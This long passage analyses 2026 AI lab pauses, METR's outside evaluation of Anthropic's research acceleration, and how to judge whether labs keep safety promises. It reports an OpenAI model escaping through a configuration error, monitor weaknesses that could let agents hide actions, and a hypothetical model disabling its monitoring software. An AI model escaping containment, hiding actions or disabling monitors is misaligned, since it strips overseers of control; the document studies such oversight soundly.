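Anthropic is using its delay mainly to reassign staff. It has transferred dozens of people from RL, pre-training and the team that runs its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 in all, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, begun replacing some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data for material that might make the next model behave badly. The number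 of fixes is hard to interpret by itself, since a security issue can be anything from a serious flaw to an outdated library. The transfers are stronger evidence that Anthropic is putting safety first, because those researchers would otherwise have been making models more capable.

### Deciding to restart

On 18 August OpenAI gave no date for restarting its largest RL run, saying it first wanted to check its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. This shows that OpenAI had some standard for restarting, but not what the standard was or how close the run came to failing it.

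More is known about the September pause, which lasted 11 days, because OpenAI published an account of it on 23 October. The restart appears not to have met the hypothetical developer's stricter rule, which required an explanation of the cause, unfamiliar tests and outside confirmation.

OpenAI explained that the model got out through an error in the settings, but that does not explain why the model took advantage of the error. OpenAI also ran new tests, which were demanding because its agents looked for weaknesses that the engineers did not know about. It concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. The word "trivially" means that this conclusion does not rule out a route that takes some effort.

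No outsider appears to have confirmed the repairs before the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous AI, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the non-profits it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes.

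Anthropic will not begin pre-training before January, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with progress by then. The fixed date makes it harder for the company to declare success after a week, but Anthropic has not described what progress would satisfy it. Its hold on general releases has a slightly clearer aim, since it lasts until the company is better at detecting and preventing misuse, though here too only Anthropic decides how much better is enough.

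Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, saw the August pause as a good sign. She thinks developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing does not require a fixed delay. That seems the right test, but how much time is enough depends entirely on the standard. Eleven days is plenty if the standard requires correcting a few settings, but very little time if it requires learning why a model looks for ways out.

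In mid-September Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that the work will be safe enough, before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise a model's capability substantially. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports his view that older safety frameworks focused too much on the release of finished models and too little on their development. A safety case written before a run would help the company see what to revise after a failure. For example, if it included the claim that a model could not reach the internet and the model then did, the company would know which part of the argument was wrong. OpenAI's September incident came within days of his statement, so the practice evidently does not prevent every failure.

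### A waiting period between models

The waiting period that Amodei announced in November is meant to apply to each new frontier model, while the other measures he announced then end when Anthropic is satisfied. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company can use the model for alignment and security work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment.

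The pause is meant to slow recursive self-improvement at the point where one generation of models starts to build the next. It gives staff time to study a new model before their research depends on it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control.

He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Even 60 days is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Anthropic would fall behind if it waited three months while its rivals did not, which is a fair reason to want a law. But 14 days may be too short to find a subtle fault, and a developer that already spends a week testing each model before internal use would lose only one more week of research.

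The effect of a pause depends largely on which models it covers. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's experiment covers models that advance the frontier. A company that improved its model in small steps could argue that no single step was significant. A company would also have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI video tools, worries instead about the proposed agency. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who could stop it.

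### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of these measures the day after Amodei announced them. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, so that AI research no longer needs people. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

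| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training put off by six weeks | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait | The developer keeps it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| 60 to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |

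The group estimates that delaying the large run by 42 days would delay dangerous capabilities by only about 5 to 7 percent of that time, or two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. They can look for better methods, test them on smaller models, and start the run in January with a better plan than they had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay in capabilities.

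The shorter wait has a larger effect because it recurs. Suppose three generations of models separate today's systems from some milestone, and each helps build the next. If research stopped during every wait, three waits of 14 days would add 42 days. In practice the staff would keep working with the previous model, so they would lose less time.

Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain medians of wide ranges. They come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full. He also calls it generous to assume that the wait would cover every small improvement, and the effect would shrink if companies exempted minor upgrades. Still, the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single number, because it rests on a simple difference between postponing one run and slowing each step of a repeated process.

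Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. He and Lifland are measuring different things. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Anthropic may also lose more progress in six weeks than it would have a year ago, since WPXI reports that METR estimates the company now improves its models about twice as fast. A delay can therefore set a company well back against its competitors and still do little to postpone the danger.

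The delay had other aims besides postponing danger. If Anthropic's new computing system prevents one theft of its model weights, the delay will have been worthwhile, even if the next model is just as capable and arrives almost as soon. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a reason not to treat the delay as a way to slow AI, but it does not measure what the engineers did with the time.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that, so the two countries would need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. If he is right, all the pauses of 2026 were far too short, but if Amodei is right that careful work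 can make the risks very small sooner, a few well-used months could matter a great deal.

### What pausing costs

OpenAI has disclosed little about what its pauses cost. It said it had "incurred great cost" in strengthening its security, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing time it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but it does not include the cost of delayed research.

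Some of the drawbacks continue after the pause ends. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. It initially restricted the model's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group that included the US government.

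The pauses after the attack delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In November OpenAI said that the September pause had also come "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, but OpenAI evidently withstood it. Between July and September, the quarter in which OpenAI paused most often, thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of some Claude models and partly to how good Astra was. A company can fall several weeks behind schedule and still gain on its competitors if its next product is better.

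Rivals did not wait for Anthropic in the autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google had planned these releases long before Amodei's announcement, so they do not show that it took advantage of the delay. Anthropic still has to take such releases into account when it decides in January whether to wait longer.

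Investors did not seem to mind the delay, but there are good reasons not to credit it with the 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at only about 7 percent. The delay was also already partly public, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

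## What outside evaluators can check

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to restart, and the public mostly had to trust the companies' accounts of what happened in between. An outside evaluator could check those accounts if the company allowed it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from the non-profit METR roughly the access it gives its own employees, which makes them embedded evaluators. METR had also been examining Anthropic's data since August, under different terms.

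### What an outsider needs to see

The hypothetical developer whose model switched off its monitoring software in 4 out of 100 runs could retrain the model, see the behaviour disappear, and publish only the results from the retrained model. Those results would not show that the stop rule had been triggered. To find this out, an evaluator would need dated test results for every version of the model, including unreleased versions, and a record of what the engineers changed between versions.

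To check whether the company obeyed the rule, the evaluator would also need records of its computing and of how staff use its models. A large training run uses so many chips that a halt should be easy to see. Internal use is harder to check, because staff can use the same model for permitted safety research and to help build its successor.

Test results alone may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an evaluator also needs the company's reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic shared the internal evidence it had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 had not passed one of its autonomy thresholds. It also shared its Alignment Stress-Testing Team's draft critique of the report. Such a critique is especially useful to an outsider because colleagues who know the work can point to the weakest parts of the argument.

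Other doubts are never written down. On 14 October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Privacy matters because an employee may not tell an evaluator that a launch was rushed if the manager who rushed it will read the notes.

### Three agreements with one evaluator

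METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 fell under three sets of terms. The table lists them in the order METR or Anthropic made them public.

| | Embedded team, announced 15 October | Review published 20 October | Assessment published 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Three authors | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Evidence | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Anthropic's internal risk report for August | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks |
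| Anthropic's control over publication | It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information | It could veto the review or remove any part | It could remove any non-public information |
| METR's right to discuss removals | It can dispute them in public | It reported that there were none | It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on it |

The review of 20 October had the weakest terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed to it before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they worked from a single document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

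Anthropic had no stated veto over the assessment of 5 November but still removed a great deal from it, so the number of removals is a poor guide to an evaluator's independence. It depends partly on how much confidential information the evaluator has seen. Someone who has seen only the company's own argument has few secrets to reveal, whereas METR's staff had seen internal figures on how Anthropic trains its models and the scores of unreleased ones.

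The embedded team has the strongest terms. Its members have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can protect customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. UA.News says Anthropic may remove these from a report, while NDTV says the team cannot access them at all. The difference matters because a team that never sees the material may not know enough to object to its omission.

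Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

### Anthropic's tiers, and OpenAI's promise

The embedded team is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals that they can challenge publicly. The highest tier adds access close to an employee's.

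SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and says the company is in early talks with Hugging Face.

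The approval requirement in the lowest tier limits what the public can learn from those reviews. If a company commissioned four reviews and approved only the two favourable ones, readers would see two independent experts who agreed with the company. No one has accused Anthropic of doing this, but a reader could not tell if it had. An easy remedy would be to announce every review when it begins, so that readers could notice if a report was missing.

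OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows narrower work at OpenAI up to early November. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found weaknesses but could not verify that these had been fixed. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities.

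Outside evaluators who attack a safeguard can show that it fails, but not whether the company follows its stop rule. Two people who spend three weeks attacking a monitoring system would not necessarily see the meeting where executives decide that a model is below a threshold.

### Whether the July models crossed the threshold

METR's most direct check on a threshold decision concerned automated research. Anthropic's early warning threshold is roughly the point at which AI lets the company make two years of normal progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development.

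Anthropic concluded in its August risk report, which covered the situation up to 15 July, that its models had not crossed this line. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR checked this by comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold should give warning before the danger arrives. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

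Crossing the threshold in July would not by itself have forced Anthropic to stop, because little of its duty to delay remained. But Anthropic would have needed the planned protections months earlier than it thought, and it was still finishing a more secure computing system in November.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in its May review of the previous risk report. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up substantially well before AI did all of it.

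That earlier report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but much of its evidence was never public. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. A company can also keep evidence from readers by leaving it out of a report, and rules about redaction don't cover that.

### How METR measured the speed-up

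The assessment of 5 November examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The public version of the report centres on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic maintains AECI, its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. Since about October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models, which shows why evaluators need to see them.

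METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, in which case part of the apparent speedup is not real.

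Another weakness of the index is that it covers only tasks a computer can grade, and much research is messier. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that can be graded this way.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. People answer such polls with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

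In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the threshold requires progress to be double both the old pace and the pace Anthropic would expect now without much help from AI.

Suppose the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2. If AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the company would have to reach twice that, 2.4, to cross the threshold. If the present pace is instead 3, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and the company would already be past the 2.8 it needed. Both cases are within the range METR considers possible. The figures also describe October, but the dispute is about July, when the pace was probably lower.

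Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based that statement on future models, so it was not conceding METR's point about July. METR's report may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic was already considering changes to its policy in early November, so the order of events is weak evidence that the report did.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

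Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the removals more fully in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive, and would also show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

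The argument has some force, because a method that speeds up AI research would help a careless developer as much as a careful one. However, the safety and commercial reasons support the same removals, so outsiders cannot tell which one decided a doubtful case. Anthropic was also about two weeks from listing its shares. It did at least let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

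Because of the removals, readers can see the conclusion but only part of the argument for it. METR admits that the public must trust its judgment more than would be ideal. This is a bigger problem because METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts with the same data might have reached a different figure.

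Such a group could test METR's judgment by reading the full report in confidence, which would not help Anthropic's rivals. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. Another evaluator with no stake in a competing developer could also read it, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either incident.

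McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic answered the question about the policy in its 10 November prospectus amendment. Its own analysis could add detail to METR's account but could not replace a second outside opinion, because the company would again choose what to show.

### Too few people, too late

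The assessment took several people a total of about 27 weeks of work. Six embedded evaluators working full time could do more than ten times as much in a year. That may still be too little. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its effort keeping up with internal documents and inevitably leave some unread.

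A small team such as METR's could check a stop rule better by following one model from its first test to its release than by trying to read everything. The team would choose the model itself, without notice, so the company would have to treat every model as one the team might choose. This would miss a problem confined to another model, but it would test the procedure, which makes up most of a stop rule.

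Delay is harder to remedy. METR's judgment about the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months. A late review can correct the record and improve the next decision, but it cannot help anyone halt the model it describes. Embedded evaluators should be faster because they don't have to wait for the company to finish a report.

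### Access at the company's invitation

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR meets that standard fairly well. It relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they normally charge for.

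Even when funded by donations, METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer might not invite it back after a harsh report. METR has published criticism of Anthropic and received more access afterwards, which so far counts against this worry. But Anthropic chose METR, and a developer that disliked METR's findings could choose a more agreeable evaluator and still truthfully claim to have an independent one.

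If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed the embedded team instead of the company doing so, Anthropic's managers could not quietly replace it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

METR seems to have received most of what it asked for during the 11 weeks of unusually open access, but Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. These gaps would matter more with a company that wanted to mislead, because an evaluator who can look only where the company permits will mainly catch honest mistakes.

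### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both work on site every day, so they can notice things that rarely appear in a report, such as a test that has been postponed twice or a team that has stopped inviting its usual critic to meetings.

Bank examiners have far more authority than METR. A regulator, rather than the bank, chooses them, and it has a legal right to see the bank's records and can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can publish its findings and object to removals, but it cannot stop a training run or a release. The hypothetical developer's redrafted stop rule gave an outside assessor more power than METR has, because work could not resume until the assessor had confirmed the repair.

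Krell adds that examiners at large banks have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Rotation helps keep examiners from growing too close to the people they watch. Six researchers who share an office with Anthropic's staff may find that distance hard to keep. Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. METR has no comparable figure for how safe a model must be, and Anthropic had written the threshold that METR assessed and had revised it in July.

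One advantage of METR's arrangement over the bank model is that METR publishes its findings. Bank examiners' findings are largely confidential, so depositors seldom learn of a problem while the regulator is dealing with it. Publication is METR's main source of influence, because it can give a board, a regulator or a worried employee a reason to act, if one of them is willing to. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could announce that too, but no law would require the company to let METR back in.

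## Judging whether a lab has kept its promise

Evaluators such as METR can establish what a lab did, but outsiders still have to work out what it is likely to do next time. A lab that pauses may be putting safety first, but it may also have been running late anyway or want to look responsible before it sells shares.

### How much a pause proves

One kind of lab might put safety first and stop even if it would lose a great deal, while another might stop only when it would lose little. Outsiders can see what a lab does but not which kind it is. An action is evidence that a lab puts safety first to the degree that the first kind would be more likely to take it than the second. If both kinds are equally likely to take an action, it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart, even if the action is welcome.

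Suppose an observer starts at even odds, and the lab announces a two-week pause on a model that it did not plan to release for months. The observer thinks a safety-first lab would do this with a probability of 0.8. The other kind would do it with a probability of 0.6, because it would lose little and gain good publicity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the lab puts safety first:

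0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

The pause has moved the observer from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

Now suppose a rule the lab published a year earlier requires it to stop. The lab stops and loses its lead as a result, and outsiders confirm that it has stopped. The observer puts the probability of all this at 0.6 for a safety-first lab, which might still decide against stopping or fail to let inspectors in, and at 0.1 for the other kind. The same formula now gives a probability of about 86 percent that the lab puts safety first.

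Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Observers multiply their starting odds by this ratio, so people who begin with different opinions can use the same evidence. The table also includes a sceptic who starts at 20 percent.

| What the observer sees | Safety-first lab | Lab that stops only when cheap | Ratio | Starting from 50 percent | Starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
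| A cheap pause | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57 percent | 25 percent |
| A costly pause that an earlier rule required and outsiders confirmed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86 percent | 60 percent |
| No confirmed pause, although the rule required one | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31 percent | 10 percent |

It would take seven pauses in which the lab gives up little to change the observer's belief more than one in which it gives up a lot, even if each were independent evidence. The seven are unlikely to be independent, because a lab that earns praise for one such pause has a reason to make another.

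These probabilities are invented, and two careful people could choose different ones. Real labs also fall between the two types, and one may be strict about biological weapons but lax about the speed of its research. The method is still useful because it makes the observer ask what a lab with the opposite priorities would have done. People who already like or dislike a company tend to skip that question.

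### Six questions about a pause

A pause is strong evidence that a lab puts safety before its mission if a lab that stops only when it has little to lose would probably not have paused. Six questions help to judge whether that is so.

*Did the lab write the rule before the case arose?* A lab that writes its rule afterwards can fit the rule to what it already wanted to do. The observer therefore needs the version in force when the lab began training the model. METR's *Published company policies* keeps dated copies of Anthropic's policy, which the company revised eight times in less than three years. Someone who quotes the wrong version can accuse the company of breaking a promise it had withdrawn, or credit it with keeping one it had not yet made.

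*Was the threshold for stopping crossed?* If it was and the lab stopped, the rule may have made the difference. A lab that stops before crossing its threshold may have good judgment, but it has not shown that its rule binds it. The question has a yes or no answer only if the threshold is clear. Zhang and colleagues relay a warning from METR's policy director that abandoning such thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and there is never one obvious moment to stop.

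One test is whether a pause hurt the lab. A lab would say it did whether or not it puts safety first, so its own statement is weak evidence. Lost customers, a lost lead or researchers moved off profitable work are better evidence. These losses also have to come from the pause. A lab that was already waiting for new chips loses nothing by calling the wait a safety measure.

A pause is stronger evidence that a lab puts safety first if its rivals carry on. When they all stop together, none falls behind the others, so even a lab that would stop only when it had little to lose might join in. A joint pause can do far more for safety than a lone one while revealing less about each company.

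*Did outsiders confirm it?* Without access to the lab's records, nobody outside can tell whether it carried on with a related model.

*Did the restart meet a condition the lab had stated in advance?* Stopping shows little commitment if the lab can restart whenever it likes. The hypothetical developer whose model switched off the software monitoring it would give strong evidence of commitment if it did not restart because it could not yet explain the behaviour, even though the model now passed every test.

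The six answers overlap, so the observer should not treat them as independent evidence. For example, a pause sets a lab back largely because its rivals continue. An observer who gave each good answer a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied all six would get 64 and be 98 percent sure, which is far too confident.

### How a broken promise shows

A lab rarely announces that it has broken a promise, so the evidence usually comes from the dates of its documents and what happens to its safety staff.

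The most telling sign is that a lab loosens a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. xAI dropped its draft thresholds the month after it released a model that exceeded one of them. Anthropic removed a threshold for automated research two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out. A lab may have an honest reason for such a change, since people often discover that a threshold is badly written when they first apply it. That explanation is more believable if the lab tightens something else at the same time, or if it gave its reasons before it knew the test results. A lab can also keep a threshold's wording but interpret it more narrowly, which outsiders will notice only if the lab explains its interpretation.

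Suppose an observer thinks a safety-first lab has a 20 percent chance of loosening a threshold at such a moment, and any other lab has a 60 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then one third. If a costly pause had left the observer 86 percent sure that a lab put safety first, seeing it loosen a threshold would lower that to about 67 percent.

Late tests are another sign, because a test cannot prevent what has already happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, cites OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". But OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so it drew criticism partly because it was more open than the others. A short delay that a lab reports itself, such as Anthropic's three-day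 delay in the first year of its policy, is hardly a sign of bad faith.

A missing safety report is easy to spot, because anyone can check whether the lab published one by the time it released the model. The risks that the report should cover begin once the public can use the model, even if the lab calls the release a preview.

A lab that invokes a written exception, says so and gives its evidence has not broken its promise. Repeated use of exceptions is more worrying, and so is use that nobody outside the lab could discover. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Until then, OpenAI could at least publish how often its leaders use that power.

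Safety staff may also leave, or stay and be overruled. In August 2026 Axios listed four recent departures from OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios did not report why they left, and AI researchers change jobs often. Departures are stronger evidence that a lab has broken its promise if safety staff leave at a higher rate than other staff, or if several of them independently describe the same problem.

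Staff also have to be free to describe what they have seen. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a former employee's non-disparagement agreement. Of the nine companies reviewed, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Silence from former staff is weak evidence that all is well if they could be sued for speaking.

### The pauses nobody sees

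A record of a lab's pauses is misleading because the public sees the pauses but usually not the times the lab should have paused and didn't.

Suppose lab A had three occasions in a year when it should have stopped, and it stopped each time. Lab B had ten, and it stopped only on the three when it had little to lose by stopping. Both labs announce three pauses, so their records look identical to outsiders. If a lab has a 30 percent chance of having little to lose on each occasion, and stops only then, it has about a 97 percent chance of having paused at least once after ten occasions (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The fact that a lab has "paused before" is therefore very weak evidence that it keeps its promise.

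More pauses may even be a bad sign, because a lab with weak security will have more incidents to respond to, while a lab that prepares its safeguards early may never need to stop. Few pauses can also result from careless testing, since a lab that does not look for dangerous behaviour will not find a reason to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work about five times in 2026. Outsiders can infer little from this about which lab is more careful, because they do not know how many occasions called for it.

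To correct for this, outsiders need to know about the decisions to continue. Each time a lab compares a model with a threshold, it could publish what it decided and who disagreed. It could withhold technical details and still give the number of decisions. But the lab would be writing this record itself, so an outside evaluator would have to check it against the original test results for a random sample of models.

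Some evidence reaches outsiders without going through the lab. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and would have known about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. But this kind of evidence exists only when a failure harms someone who notices. Outsiders would not learn from it that staff had used a dangerous model for months without an accident.

### The White House commitments

There is no good public record of how often labs should have stopped, but there is a record of some easier promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. None of the commitments was a promise to stop. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the companies had shown that they kept these commitments.

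The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

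The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the other nine scored between 37 and 53. The averages for the eight commitments vary even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92 percent |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64 percent |
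| Research on risks to society | 55 percent |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53 percent |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35 percent |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35 percent |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 percent |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 percent |

The last row has two figures because the paper reports two different scores for Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir scores zero in the introduction, which makes the average 17 percent, and 100 in the detailed results, which makes it 23 percent. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their model weights.

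The high score for marking AI-made content is inflated because half the companies make no models that produce audio or images, and most of those got full credit because they had nothing to mark. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

The study's main limit is that it measures disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so would score zero, though it might have good security reasons for its silence. A company could also earn a point while doing something else that undermined the same goal. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later, but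 the first group may have been doing more of what the White House asked before they signed.

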